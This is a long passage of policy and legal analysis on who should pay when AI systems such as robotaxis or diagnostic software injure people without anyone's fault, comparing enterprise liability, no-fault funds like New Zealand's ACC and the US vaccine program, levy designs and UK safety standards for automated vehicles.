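Lawyers often trace strict product liability to Justice Roger Traynor's separate opinion in the California Supreme Court case *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co* (1944) (Chamallas and Finley, 2020, *Commentary on Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling Co. of Fresno*). A bottle had broken in a waitress's hand and cut her deeply, but she could not show what the company had done wrong. The majority still allowed her to recover damages, reasoning that the bottle would probably not have exploded if the company had taken care. An engineer had testified that the standard tests for new bottles were almost infallible, so a defective bottle suggested that someone had failed to test or inspect it properly.

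Traynor agreed with the result but thought the company should pay even if it had not been negligent. He argued that an injury can overwhelm the person who suffers it, but a manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost among its customers. Injuries happen haphazardly, but the risk is constant, and the manufacturer is best placed to provide constant protection against it. This reasoning fits robotaxis better than the majority's does, because no test of driving software is close to infallible, so a crash is weaker evidence of carelessness than an exploding bottle is. However, Traynor still required a defect, which a victim may be unable to prove after a system error.

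The legal philosopher Tony Honoré gave a more general reason, which Keating quotes. Whoever receives the income if a business does well normally bears the loss if it does badly. By this principle, a robotaxi company that keeps the profit from millions of safe rides should pay for the few that injure somebody. But passengers also benefit from the rides, and other people benefit from safer roads, so the principle supports charging the company without showing that it should pay everything.

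Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, focuses on the risks people impose on each other rather than on their profits. People who impose similar risks on each other must accept the resulting injuries, but anyone who imposes a greater risk than he faces in return should normally compensate those it injures. Two pilots in the same airspace endanger each other equally. But a pilot who crashes into a house owes the people inside compensation, even if he flew carefully, because they didn't endanger him. Motorists likewise impose a risk on pedestrians that pedestrians don't impose on them.

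Fletcher's principle clearly favours a pedestrian hit by a robotaxi, but gives a strange result when a robotaxi injures someone driving an ordinary car. Other vehicles run into the back of driverless cars far more often than the reverse. If the human driver imposes the greater risk, the principle gives her no claim after a system error, however carefully she was driving. The principle is also hard to apply to a passenger, who endangers nobody in the car but helps to cause the trip. Fletcher acknowledges that risks can be hard to compare, as when one person drives a car and another rides a bicycle.

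Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, finds no compelling moral reason to make compensation depend on whether a risk is reciprocal. Slavny thinks two other considerations override reciprocity: how far each party could have avoided the risk and who benefits from the activity. These seem to explain the robotaxi cases better. The careful human driver could do nothing about the robotaxi's software, while the company could at least decide where and when to run the car.

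### Enterprise liability

Keating combines several of these ideas in a defence of *enterprise liability*. Under this rule, a business pays for the accidents typical of its activity, even if it was not careless, and spreads the cost among those who take part in the activity and benefit from it. Keating argues that when one person accidentally injures another in a chance encounter, strict liability merely moves a crushing loss from one unlucky person to another, but an organised activity can spread the loss. If a company sells enough bottles of Coke, some will certainly burst, and it can include the cost of the injuries in the price of every bottle.

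Driverless cars move driving from the first of Keating's two worlds towards the second. Under strict liability, an uninsured driver who injures someone through no fault of his own would have to pay the whole cost himself. A fleet operator can predict roughly how many people its cars will injure and spread the cost over millions of fares. The same rule could therefore be harsh for the uninsured driver and fair for a robotaxi company.

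Keating argues that enterprise liability is fair to victims because they no longer bear a large loss for an activity that mainly benefits others. Even a victim who uses robotaxis doesn't gain enough from them to make up for losing a leg. The rule is also fair to the company, which chose to impose the risk for its own advantage and should pay for that choice and for its power to endanger people without asking them. Finally, it is fair among those who impose similar risks, because they share a cost that would otherwise fall on whoever's car happened to hit somebody.

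A robotaxi company could be right to run its cars and still owe compensation for the harm they cause. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), for example, a captain kept his ship tied to a dock during a storm, and the ship did $500 of damage to it. Putting out to sea would have been foolhardy, but the court still made the shipowner pay. As Keating interprets the case, damaging the dock was justified only on condition that the shipowner paid for it.

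Abraham and Rabin (2019), in *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents*, apply this approach to highly automated cars and call it "manufacturer enterprise responsibility". Manufacturers would finance compensation for passengers, pedestrians, cyclists and others the cars injure, without proof of a defect. There would be a few exceptions, such as a pedestrian who stepped directly in front of a car.

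Abraham and Rabin would charge makers rather than owners because owners have no control over how the car drives. Makers decide how much to spend on safety, and paying for accidents that nobody can yet prevent gives them a reason to look for ways to do so. Suppose two cars collide because one fails to transmit its position to the other. Under their proposal, the maker of the car whose equipment worked would still pay for injuries to that car's passengers. This gives the maker a reason to design cars that can cope when another car's transmitter fails, though it seems harsh.

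### Could the cost delay a life-saving technology?

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin worry that heavy liability could make developing driverless cars too risky for companies. They argue that if the cars save lives, governments have a strong moral reason to limit makers' liability, though not to remove it altogether. Human drivers covering the large fleet's annual distance would be involved in about 560 deaths at the average American rate, compared with the fleet's 100. Delaying such a fleet by one year would therefore result in about 460 more deaths.

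Whether liability would cause such a delay is uncertain. Abraham and Rabin expect little effect, because the potential profits are enormous and regular payments into a fund are more predictable than lawsuits. Liability for deaths would cost about a cent a mile, which a large operator could probably add to its prices without losing many customers. A small company might have more trouble, particularly if insurers feared that one software flaw could cause hundreds of injuries at once.

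Charging only for the harm driverless cars cause could also keep more people in ordinary cars, which are more dangerous, because a robotaxi company would pay for the pedestrians its cars injure but earn nothing for the injuries they prevent. One remedy is to charge for the harm ordinary cars cause as well. An article from the Cato Institute argues for making carmakers responsible for accident costs, many of which now fall on medical and disability insurers or taxpayers. At $5 million per death, the charge would be about six cents a mile for human driving and about one cent for driverless cars. Charging both would give driverless cars an advantage of five cents a mile, while charging only driverless cars would put them at a one-cent disadvantage.

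### Should everyone pay?

If the cost of an injury should be spread among many people, why should only customers share it? The legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein raises a version of this objection. He argues that defenders of enterprise liability want to protect victims from bad luck, but compensate only those whose bad luck has a particular kind of cause. A pedestrian who loses a leg to a robotaxi would receive money, while one who loses a leg to a falling tree might get nothing. Keating answers that harm from human activity raises questions of justice and natural misfortune does not. That is a reason to make the robotaxi company pay, but the pedestrian hit by the tree needs help just as much.

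New Zealand's Woodhouse Report of 1967, written by a royal commission under the judge Owen Woodhouse, set out a principle of *community responsibility*, under which the whole community should support people injured in accidents, whether at work, at home or on the road. The commission reasoned that everybody benefits from activities such as work and driving, which injure a predictable number of people every year, so everybody should help those who happen to be injured. It criticised negligence claims as a lottery, in which two people with the same injury could receive very different amounts depending on what they could prove.

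This principle suits system errors. Driverless cars make the streets safer even for people who never ride in them, and nobody can predict which careful person a rare error will injure. The principle also treats a child who runs out in front of a faultless human driver the same as a child whom a faultless company's robotaxi fails to detect. Rules that apply only to AI would compensate the second child but perhaps not the first.

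The obvious objection to public compensation is that taxpayers would be subsidising private profit. The large fleet's subsidy would be about $500 million a year for deaths alone. A cleaner who can't afford robotaxis would help to pay for the injuries they cause, while shareholders kept the profit. Keating argues that people who don't benefit from an activity can reasonably object to paying for it when those who do benefit could pay as easily. The company would also have less reason to make its cars safer. An update that prevented one death a year would save it $5 million if it had to pay compensation, but nothing if the public paid.

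These objections apply more to general taxation than to community responsibility. A government can guarantee compensation to every injured person and still recover the money from the industries that cause the injuries. Similarly, on Fletcher's account, a person who could not have known about a danger may be excused from paying, but the victim keeps her right to compensation and might deserve priority in a public insurance scheme. A robotaxi company could seldom use this excuse, since it knows some of its cars will hit people, but a small company whose product had a very unusual flaw might.

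### Should the loss stay with the victim?

Leaving the cost with the victim is more defensible than it may seem. If the cars have lowered everyone's risk, the pedestrian has already benefited, even though she was unlucky. She would also have received nothing if a human driver had hit her through no fault of his own. Moving money through courts and insurers is expensive, and people can insure themselves. For someone with a 1-in-100,000 yearly chance of being killed by the fleet's cars, $5 million of cover would cost $50 a year, plus the insurer's expenses.

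Fletcher describes similar reasoning in nineteenth-century law. If a tram occasionally left its tracks and preventing this would raise fares too much, judges could accept the accidents for the sake of cheap transport and leave the loss with whoever was hurt. Fletcher asks why passengers should benefit at an innocent person's expense. The tram's usefulness is a good reason to let it run, but it doesn't justify making one injured person bear the loss for everybody's convenience.

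The fall in total risk doesn't justify leaving the harm with the pedestrian either. She shares the benefit of safer streets with millions of people but would bear the harm alone. Abraham and Rabin add that the law does not excuse a product's flaws just because an older product was worse. A chainsaw's guard can be defective even if the saw is twice as safe as one without a guard. They make this point about design defects, but it also weakens the claim that being safer than human drivers settles what a company owes.

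Private insurance would spread the loss, but mostly among potential victims. The pedestrian would pay $50 a year to protect herself against cars from which other people profit, and the people least able to afford the premium would be the most likely to go without. For these reasons, most writers on the question reject leaving the loss with the victim when others can share it at low cost. Leaving it with the victim is easier to justify when the injury is minor, since handling a claim for a bruised elbow could cost more than the compensation.

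### A pedestrian and a patient

Suppose the pedestrian hit by the robotaxi loses $200,000 in wages and medical costs. If users should pay, a levy on fares would cover the loss, and the passenger in the car would pay no more than any other passenger. Under enterprise liability, the company would pay and recover the money through its prices, so passengers would bear much of the cost. For a robotaxi, then, the levy and enterprise liability differ less in who finally pays than in who has a reason to improve the software. Under community responsibility, taxpayers would fund the pedestrian's compensation unless the government charged the company. She would bear the loss herself only under the view that losses should stay where they fall.

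Suppose a hospital's AI system misses a patient's cancer, although its developer and the hospital took every reasonable precaution. Kauppinen's argument gives no reason to make the patient pay. The system was meant to help her, she may not have known the hospital used it, and if she did, refusing the scan would hardly have been reasonable. The hospital counts as the user because it chose the system. A levy on users would therefore fall on hospitals, which would pass it on to patients, insurers or taxpayers.

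Enterprise liability would also place the loss on the hospital and the developer, since missed cancers are a typical risk of diagnosis. But the robotaxi broke a healthy person's bones, whereas the AI system missed a cancer the patient already had. Fletcher's principle is therefore little help here, and compensation should cover only the difference that an earlier diagnosis would have made. If the error lowered her chance of survival from 70 to 40 per cent, she should be compensated for those 30 percentage points, not for her whole life expectancy.

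Full compensation would also cost far more in medicine than on the roads. If driverless cars replaced all American drivers and cut deaths by 82 per cent, paying $5 million for each remaining death would cost about $35 billion a year. Even if AI halved the estimated 795,000 deaths and permanent disabilities that diagnostic errors cause in the United States each year, paying only $500,000 to each remaining victim would cost about $200 billion. A hospital that had to pay for every missed disease might stop treating patients who are hard to diagnose. The case for public money is therefore stronger in medicine. Where the public already funds the hospital, much the same taxpayers would pay under either enterprise liability or community responsibility.

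Defenders of a levy, enterprise liability and community responsibility can agree that neither the pedestrian nor the patient should bear a large loss alone, and that the robotaxi's passenger should not pay the whole bill just because she was in the car. They disagree mainly about how widely to spread the cost. Charging the robotaxi company has the advantage that the company can both improve the software and collect the money from its riders. In a hospital, the developer may control the software while the hospital decides which patients to use it on, so charging only one of them would leave the other with less reason to prevent missed cancers.

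## How do no-fault compensation schemes work, and would one suit AI?

A *no-fault scheme* is a fund or insurance arrangement that compensates injured people without requiring proof of fault. It is an obvious candidate for residual harm, because a system error can injure someone even when nobody was careless. Governments already use such schemes for accidents in general, vaccine injuries and car crashes.

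The most important choice in designing a no-fault scheme is the *trigger*, the kind of event that entitles a person to payment. The designers must also decide how claimants prove that the event caused their injury, what the scheme pays, who funds it, and whether claimants can still sue. Three working schemes differ on these points.

| | New Zealand accident compensation | US vaccine injury program | US no-fault motor insurance |
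|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Any accidental injury, and some injuries from work or medical treatment | An injury from one of 16 vaccines | Any injury in a car crash |
| Proof of cause | The accident caused the injury | Presumed for listed injuries; otherwise the claimant must prove it | The crash caused the injury |
| Payment | Treatment, rehabilitation and part of lost earnings | Medical costs, lost earnings and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering, or $250,000 for a death | Medical costs and some lost earnings, usually up to a limit |
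| Funding | Levies on employers, workers and vehicle users, plus taxes | A tax on each dose | Drivers' premiums |
| Right to sue | Removed for compensation | Only after using the program, and with limits | Kept for serious injuries |

### New Zealand's general scheme

New Zealand's scheme began in 1974 and follows the Woodhouse Report's principle of community responsibility. The state-owned Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC) runs it. Someone who breaks a leg falling off a ladder gets the same help as someone whose leg a careless driver broke, and neither can sue for compensation.

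The scheme is very large for a country of just over five million people. In 2024 it accepted two million claims from 1.6 million people, according to RNZ's *ACC supported 160,000 people at a cost of $2.5 billion last year* (2025). In the New Zealand National Party's *Turnaround Plan a win for injured New Zealanders*, a minister said that in 2025 the scheme spent NZ$4.4 billion on treatment and rehabilitation and NZ$3.1 billion on weekly payments to more than 160,000 people who could not work. Those weekly payments averaged about NZ$19,000 per recipient over the year.

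The scheme is still hard to afford, even without disputes about fault. RNZ's *ACC's plan to avoid $26 billion deficit* (2026) reports that people are taking longer to return to work, particularly after non-serious injuries, and that ACC plans to hire more case managers, among other measures. The plan may be working, since ACC's *March 2026 Quarterly Performance Report* (2026) shows a deficit of only NZ$62 million for the year to date and credits better rehabilitation. A no-fault fund still has to assess how badly people are hurt and when they have recovered.

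New Zealand's no-fault accident scheme would already cover a pedestrian injured by a robotaxi. She would not have to show that the software was defective, that the company was careless or even that the car was driving itself. The scheme's difficult boundary is between accidents and illness. It normally covers someone who can't work after a crash but not someone who can't work after a stroke, who may need just as much help.

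### The American vaccine program

Congress created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program in 1986 because it feared that lawsuits against manufacturers would cause vaccine shortages. The Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026) describes how it works. An injured person files a petition against the federal health secretary, not the manufacturer, and a court official called a special master decides it. A 75-cent tax on each dose pays for the awards.

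The program publishes a table of the injuries associated with each vaccine and how soon the first symptoms must appear. If a claimant's injury matches the table, the program presumes that the vaccine caused it unless there is proof of another cause (Rizek, 2025, *Overview and Updates of the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP)*). If it doesn't match, the claimant must show that the vaccine more likely than not caused the injury. That requires a medical theory connecting the two, a logical sequence of cause and effect, and plausible timing.

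A claimant with a substantial claim must use the program before suing a manufacturer. She can then reject its judgment and go to court, or leave the program if she has no decision after 240 days. But the law generally bars lawsuits over unavoidable side effects, which are a form of residual harm. The program is therefore usually the only source of compensation for the injuries that most resemble system errors.

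*Data & Statistics* (2026), from HRSA, the federal agency that reviews the medical evidence, shows that the program has compensated half of the 26,670 petitions decided since 1988. It compensated 74 per cent of the decided petitions filed between 2006 and 2024, or about two people for every million doses distributed. Around 60 per cent of awards come from settlements where the government has not concluded that the vaccine caused the injury. The program therefore avoids many arguments about cause as well as those about fault.

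However, a decision takes two to three years on average. Petitions rose by 62 per cent in the ten years to 2025, but the law allows only eight special masters, and more than 3,400 petitions were waiting in September 2025.

The program still involves lawyers. In the 2025 fiscal year, claimants received $142.9 million in 1,037 awards, about $138,000 each. Lawyers' fees and costs took another $63.8 million, or 45 cents for every dollar that reached a claimant. The Office of Management and Budget (2026) also lists $15.2 million for HRSA's administration in the 2026 fiscal year, and the court and the government's lawyers cost extra. But claimants pay their lawyers nothing, and the program usually pays reasonable fees even when a claim fails. Someone with a modest injury can therefore get a lawyer, whereas few lawyers would sue a robotaxi company over a similar injury.

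Critics often object that no-fault schemes pay too little, and the vaccine program supports that objection. It pays a family $250,000 for a death, the amount Congress set in 1986, though prices have roughly tripled since then. An AI fund could keep its awards from losing value by linking them to wages or prices from the start.

### How much depends on the proof of cause

A second American program, which covers injuries from COVID-19 vaccines and other emergency medical products, shows that a no-fault scheme can still leave most claimants uncompensated when causation is hard to prove. Claimants don't have to prove negligence, but if their injury is not on an official table, they need "compelling, reliable, valid, medical and scientific evidence" that the product directly caused it. By June 2026 the program had decided 8,004 claims and found 149 eligible, less than 2 per cent, according to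 HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026).

Most of the others failed for procedural reasons. Claimants had not supplied medical records in 3,081 cases and had missed the one-year deadline in 2,673. Of the claims decided on the evidence, only about 8 per cent succeeded. The two programs receive different kinds of claims, so their success rates are not strictly comparable, but a gap between 74 per cent and 2 per cent is too large to ignore. For an AI fund, the rules on evidence and deadlines could matter more to victims than not having to prove fault.

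A table of presumed injuries makes proof easier, but someone has to decide which injuries to list. The health secretary controls the vaccine table, subject to public consultation and court challenges. In 2017 the department added shoulder injuries from badly placed injections. It published a rule removing them in January 2021 but later withdrew it. The Congressional Research Service notes press speculation that the current secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., may try to add autism, although research has found no link with vaccines. In October 2026 Kennedy began a new effort to document health problems after vaccination, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *US health secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries*. An AI fund's table would also face pressure, with companies wanting fewer injuries listed and claimants wanting more.

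### Why some states gave up no-fault motor insurance

Massachusetts introduced the first American no-fault motor law in 1971, and about a dozen states have one now. After a crash, injured people claim medical costs and some lost earnings from their own side's insurer, regardless of who caused the crash. Lawmakers hoped insurers would pay quickly and lower legal costs would bring premiums down.

Unlike New Zealand, these states kept lawsuits for more serious injuries, so they had to define "serious". Some describe the injuries that qualify, while others set an amount of medical spending. In Massachusetts, a person can generally sue for pain and suffering once her medical bills exceed $2,000. This threshold encourages people to get more treatment, since someone with bills of $1,900 could qualify to sue after a few more physiotherapy visits.

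Premiums in many no-fault states rose instead of falling, largely because of medical costs, and fraudulent claims added to the increase in some places. Nevada, Georgia, Connecticut and Colorado returned to fault-based insurance, Colorado by letting its law expire in 2003. Michigan, which had promised crash victims unlimited medical care for life, changed its law in 2019 to let drivers buy less coverage.

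These failures show that no-fault compensation saves little if insurers must pay every medical bill while courts still hear the largest claims, but not that it is unworkable. An AI fund that paid for minor injuries and left serious ones to the courts would repeat the mistake, since proving a software defect is most worth a lawyer's time when the injury is serious.

### What would a robotaxi levy cost?

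A levy on robotaxis is fairly easy to price. Waymo's cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. If an average award is $100,000 and the fund pays once for each crash, the payments come to $67,000 per million miles, or 6.7 cents a mile. If the software causes a quarter of these crashes and the fund pays only for those, the levy falls to 1.7 cents a mile. On a five-mile ride, the levy would be 34 cents for the first fund and 8 cents for the second.

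Both assumptions are rough. Some crashes injure several people, which would raise the levy, but the average award could be much smaller. Rova's *ACC says injuries in 2025 cost NZ the same as Palmy taking* reports that road injuries cost New Zealand's scheme NZ$792 million in 2025 and made up less than 2 per cent of its claims. The scheme accepts about two million claims a year, so each road claim cost at least NZ$20,000 on average, or about US$12,000. With awards of that size, covering every robotaxi crash would cost less than a cent a mile. An American fund could not easily match this, because New Zealand's health care is cheaper and its scheme doesn't pay ordinary damages for pain and suffering, but the size of awards still matters as much as what triggers them.

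Under the narrower trigger, someone has to decide which crashes the software caused. If disputes cost as much as in the vaccine program, 45 cents for each dollar paid, the levy would rise from 1.7 to about 2.4 cents. That is still much less than the 6.7 cents for covering every crash, so the argument for covering every crash is that injured people get paid without waiting for an investigation, not that it saves money overall.

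Most of the extra five cents would also pay for other people's mistakes, because human drivers cause most of the crashes that remain. Robotaxi passengers would in effect be insuring the drivers who run into them, which would make the safer form of transport more expensive. The fund could reduce this subsidy by compensating everyone and then recovering money from the insurer of any driver at fault, much as British insurers must pay first and claim from others later. If human drivers caused three quarters of the crashes and each had only $25,000 of cover, the fund would recover about 1.3 cents a mile, leaving a levy of 5.4 cents. If they all had enough insurance to pay in full, the levy would fall back to 1.7 cents. The 3.7-cent difference is due to drivers carrying too little insurance, and requiring them to buy more would be a better remedy than charging robotaxi passengers.

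A still narrower trigger, which seems to match the problem exactly, would cover only system errors, the crashes that are nobody's fault. It would be self-defeating because the victim would have to rule out a careless engineer, mechanic, remote assistant and driver, which is harder than proving that one of them was careless. The company might support her claim that nobody was to blame, while its insurer blamed another driver. A workable fund therefore has to compensate people whether or not anyone was at fault, and then pursue anyone who was careless.

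### Would companies still have reason to improve?

The standard objection to no-fault schemes is that they weaken incentives for safety. The strength of this objection depends on how the fund sets its levy.

Suppose a company drives a tenth of the industry's miles and has 1.5 injury crashes per million miles. At $100,000 a crash, it causes 15 cents of harm a mile. A software improvement costing 2 cents a mile would halve that, saving 7.5 cents. If every company pays the same levy per mile, the saving is spread over the whole industry and the company's levy falls by only 0.75 cents, so it would lose money by making the improvement. If its levy reflects its own record, it keeps the whole 7.5 cents, so the improvement is worth making.

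The vaccine tax has the first of these faults. HRSA's figures imply about 3.1 awards per million doses of flu vaccine and 0.4 per million doses of hepatitis A vaccine, yet the tax on each is 75 cents. New Zealand links payments more closely to results. Employers that manage their own workers' injury claims can get up to 90 per cent off their work levy, according to Insurance Business' *ACC's rehabilitation gains mask a growing levy risk*. About 459 employers, with 21 per cent of the national workforce, take part. These employers have a strong financial reason to prevent injuries, but also a reason to dispute their workers' claims.

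Charging by record works badly for small companies because their records depend so much on luck. An operator that drives 3 million miles a year at Waymo's crash rate expects two injury crashes, but has about a one-in-seven chance of having none and a similar chance of having four or more. Insurers deal with this by averaging a customer's own record with the industry's:

levy = *w* × (company's own cost per mile) + (1 − *w*) × (industry's cost per mile)

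The weight *w* is close to 0 for a small company and close to 1 for a large one. If the industry's cost is 6.7 cents and *w* is 0.2, a small operator pays 5.4 cents after a year without crashes. A large operator with half the industry's crash rate and a *w* of 0.9 pays 3.7 cents. The large operator, whose software affects the most people, therefore has nearly the full incentive to improve it.

Steven Shavell has proposed separating what companies pay from what victims receive by having damages go to the state. Suppose a collision between two driverless cars would cause $200,000 of harm, and either company could prevent it for $120,000. If each company pays half of the harm, neither has a reason to prevent it, because spending $120,000 would save it only $100,000. If each must pay the state the full $200,000, either would save money by preventing the collision. The state would collect twice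 the victims' loss, but the victims would receive only what they had lost, from a public fund or an insurer. If both companies instead paid the full amount to the victims as ordinary damages, the victims would receive twice their loss.

Lawsuits can win victims money, but they can also force a company to hand over internal records and explain itself in public. Claims under the vaccine program largely don't do this, because the manufacturer isn't a party to them. A fund for AI could lose the same evidence, which is part of what victims want besides money.

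But a fund also brings together evidence that would otherwise be spread across separate lawsuits. If 30 people claim for crashes near road works, the fund can see a pattern that no single court would. Companies also often settle lawsuits confidentially. In the law that created the vaccine program, Congress also required a national system for reporting harmful reactions. An AI fund would need something similar, including the power to demand a car's records and a duty to publish what it finds, because otherwise a company could pay its levy and keep its mistakes private. With both, the fund might reveal more about how systems fail than occasional trials do. It could also leave victims free to sue over reckless or dishonest conduct.

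### A state fund for experiments

In *Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI*, Tran (2025) argues for a state-backed no-fault scheme, inspired by the vaccine program, for AI tested in *regulatory sandboxes*. In a sandbox, companies test new products on the public under supervision while a regulator temporarily relaxes some rules. The companies usually remain liable if somebody gets hurt. Tran thinks this protects victims poorly, because the relaxed rules may remove grounds for a claim, opaque systems make responsibility hard to establish, and some harms are too widespread for one company to put right.

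Tran gives four reasons for the state to step in. The state helps create the risk by designing and supervising the experiments. Victims would no longer have to work out how an opaque system failed. Small companies, especially in poorer countries, could take part without risking ruin. And people might trust the experiments more if they knew compensation was available.

The first reason is the most specific to public funding. If a regulator lets a delivery robot use pavements under rules that would normally forbid it, a pedestrian who trips over the robot can fairly say that the state exposed her to it. The other three reasons apply just as well to a fund that companies pay for. Tran's scheme would use public money, but the vaccine program it is modelled on pays compensation from a tax on the product. Tran mainly makes the case for a fund, and leaves open whether it would replace lawsuits and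 how governments and companies would divide the cost.

Tran (2026) is more cautious about state funding outside sandboxes. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* finds wide support among scholars for compensating AI's victims without proof of fault, but much less for making the state pay. Vaccines protect the public as a whole, whereas private companies develop most AI for profit, so a state guarantee would subsidise those profits. It might also tempt governments to compete for business by offering generous cover. Tran thinks state money is easier to justify when the government deploys the system, develops it with a company or supervises an experiment with it.

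### A permanent fund paid for by companies

A permanent fund could avoid that objection by charging the companies. In the European Union, the fund's scope could follow the AI Act, which already defines high-risk systems and the providers responsible for their safety. Providers would contribute, and anyone physically or psychologically injured by a high-risk system could claim without proving a defect. One assessor could decide simple claims, and a panel of three could decide difficult ones. Ordinary liability law would still cover property damage and financial losses, and the fund could recover what it paid from careless providers.

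Using the Act's categories would save years of argument about definitions, but the Act also counts many systems for screening job applicants and assessing borrowers as high-risk. These mostly cause financial harm, which the fund wouldn't cover. Their providers would be paying for injuries that their products hardly ever cause, unless the fund set separate rates for each kind of system.

Another approach is a fund that pays only when ordinary liability fails. Under international treaties, the owner of an oil tanker is strictly liable for a spill up to a limit. Companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea finance a fund that pays if the owner can't or if the damage exceeds the limit. In Germany, motor insurers contribute to a fund for people injured by unidentified or uninsured vehicles. A similar fund for AI would be cheaper than a full no-fault scheme and would preserve each company's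 liability. But to cover any residual harm, it would have to pay when nobody is legally liable, as well as when the liable company has no money.

### When one flaw injures thousands

A levy set for an average year will not cover a very bad one. If a hidden flaw in the large fleet's software led to $2.75 billion of death claims in one year, paying them would take almost six years' income from a levy of one cent a mile.

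One protection is to build up reserves. The vaccine fund held $4.7 billion in November 2025, according to Rizek, which is almost 23 years of payments at the 2025 rate. It took decades to accumulate that much, and a new AI fund might face its heaviest losses as early as its second year.

Tran suggests learning from nuclear power, where a single accident could bankrupt an operator. Private insurers in the United States were reluctant to cover reactors until Congress divided the risk into layers in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Operators had to buy private insurance coverage, initially about $60 million, and the federal government guaranteed further compensation. Congress later replaced most of that guarantee by requiring all reactor operators to contribute after a serious accident at any reactor.

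In the $2.75 billion year, the company responsible might pay the first $500 million through its own insurance, and all robotaxi companies together might pay the next $1 billion. The state would pay the remaining $1.25 billion and recover it through higher levies over the following decade, so the public would be lending the industry money rather than subsidizing it. Sharing the second layer would also give each company a reason to care about its rivals' safety. But if only three companies run robotaxis and one has just gone bankrupt, the other two may be unable to pay, in which case the loan would become a subsidy.

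### When nobody can tell whom the system harmed

Many other AI harms are harder to identify than a car crash, which has an obvious victim, a time and a place, and usually a recording. Suppose human recruiters wrongly reject 20 of every 100 good applicants, and a screening program rejects the same 20 plus five more. The program has harmed five people, but nobody can tell which of the 25 they are.

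Each rejected applicant has a 20 per cent chance of being one of the five. If the fund required proof that the program more likely than not caused the loss, all 25 would fail. If it presumed causation, as the vaccine program does for injuries on its table, all 25 would succeed and the fund would pay for five times the actual harm. It could instead pay everyone a fifth of their loss. With losses of $10,000 each, all 25 applicants would receive $2,000. The company would pay $50,000 in total, which equals the harm done, but the five people it harmed would each recover only a fifth of their loss, and the other 20 would be paid for losses the program did not cause.

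Even this requires knowing how many people the recruiters would have rejected, and applicants must learn that a program screened them. When harm is spread this widely, it is easier for a fund to charge companies fairly than to compensate victims. Testing such programs and forcing companies to correct them would probably help applicants more than small payments years later.

Diagnosis falls between the two. The patient is identifiable, but she was already ill, and not every cancer that a doctor finds late was visible earlier. A no-fault scheme therefore needs a standard for what counts as a missed diagnosis, or it will insure people against cancer itself. The scheme could have several other AI systems and an experienced radiologist examine the old scan without knowing what happened, and compensate the patient if most of them see the tumour. This would cost little and would not require judging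 whether anyone was careless. But AI systems tend to fail on some of the same patients, so a patient would get nothing if the other systems also missed a visible tumour.

### Should a scheme cover only AI?

An AI-only fund would pay the family of a child hit by a robotaxi but not the family of a child hit by a careful human driver. American vaccine compensation programs already treat similar victims differently. Someone who gets a flu vaccine in one arm and a COVID-19 vaccine in the other has very different odds of compensation depending on which vaccine injures her.

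In hospitals, it may become impossible to separate injuries caused by AI from those caused by clinicians. If a program marks a scan as normal and a tired radiologist agrees after a few seconds, both have missed the tumour. A fund for AI injuries alone would have to decide how much the program had contributed, and hospitals and developers would have opposing interests in the answer. A scheme that covers all injuries from medical treatment, as New Zealand's does, need not separate the two. The case for no-fault compensation is therefore stronger for medical treatment in general than for medical AI alone, though a general scheme would cost far more.

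On the roads, a general scheme could also favour the safer vehicle. At $100,000 per injury crash, human drivers' rate of 3.77 crashes per million miles would come to 38 cents a mile, compared with 6.7 cents for Waymo. The actual levies would be lower, because a fund for all crashes would have to split the cost of each collision between the vehicles involved to avoid charging for it twice. But if levies were based on each group's crash record, human drivers would still pay several times as much per mile. Both children's families could claim from the same fund.

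## When is it legitimate to deploy a system that will harm some people at random?

Deploying driverless cars is beneficial if they prevent more injuries than they cause, but it is *legitimate* only if whoever imposes the risk is entitled to do so, on terms that the people exposed can accept. Similarly, a doctor who vaccinates a sleeping patient without asking may do her good, but he has no right to do it. A robotaxi company could reduce deaths and still wrong people on the street by launching without permission, hiding its crashes or leaving the injured to pay their own bills.

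### Safer than which drivers?

The least demanding approval standard is a *positive risk balance*, under which a system may go on the road if it causes less total harm than the human activity it replaces. A German government ethics commission adopted this standard for driverless cars in 2017. *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) points out that the standard does not specify how much safer than human drivers the cars must be. Because the comparison includes drunk and distracted drivers, the standard offers careful people little protection. In the invented region of careful and reckless people, software that cut deaths by 5 per cent would pass even though it made careful people much less safe.

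Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is stricter. The government must write safety principles that aim to make approved vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make the roads safer than they would be without those vehicles. If everyone in the invented region used software that drove as well as its careful drivers, a careful driver's yearly risk would fall from 7 to about 5 in 100,000, because she would no longer meet reckless drivers. The second aim is also needed because a car could drive as safely as a careful person and still increase deaths if it drew enough passengers off trains.

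Before the Act, the Law Commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland consulted on three standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through fault, and the average driver. Respondents agreed only that the vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general. The second standard would have been the strictest about system errors. Taken literally, it would exclude a car that hit even one pedestrian whom a careful driver would have seen, however many other lives the car saved.

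In June 2026 the government began consulting on its draft principles. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) proposes careful and competent driving as the minimum standard. The department reasons that matching careful drivers should make roads safer, because average human driving includes that of impaired and distracted drivers. It adds that nobody has defined a higher standard or found a way to measure one. A draft UN regulation uses the same standard, and the department expects extra British requirements to delay the cars and their benefits.

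The department rejected a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions, because British deployments will be too small for some time to show whether a car has met it. Officials would instead judge how a vehicle behaves, using ten draft principles. Self-driving vehicles should:

1. obey traffic laws and the Highway Code
2. stay under control at all times
3. anticipate and respond to hazards
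4. adapt to road and weather conditions
5. behave predictably
6. improve road safety for all
7. interact safely with other road users, especially vulnerable ones
8. interact safely with emergency services
9. drive themselves only within the limits of their design
10. suit the territory where they operate.

The sixth principle includes avoiding "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users", which would count against a car that endangered road workers. The word "disproportionate" allows some increase, but the department explains that safer roads should not come at any group's expense. Under the tenth principle, any comparison with human drivers should use people who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. That would correct the main weakness of Waymo's published benchmark, if regulators can find the data.

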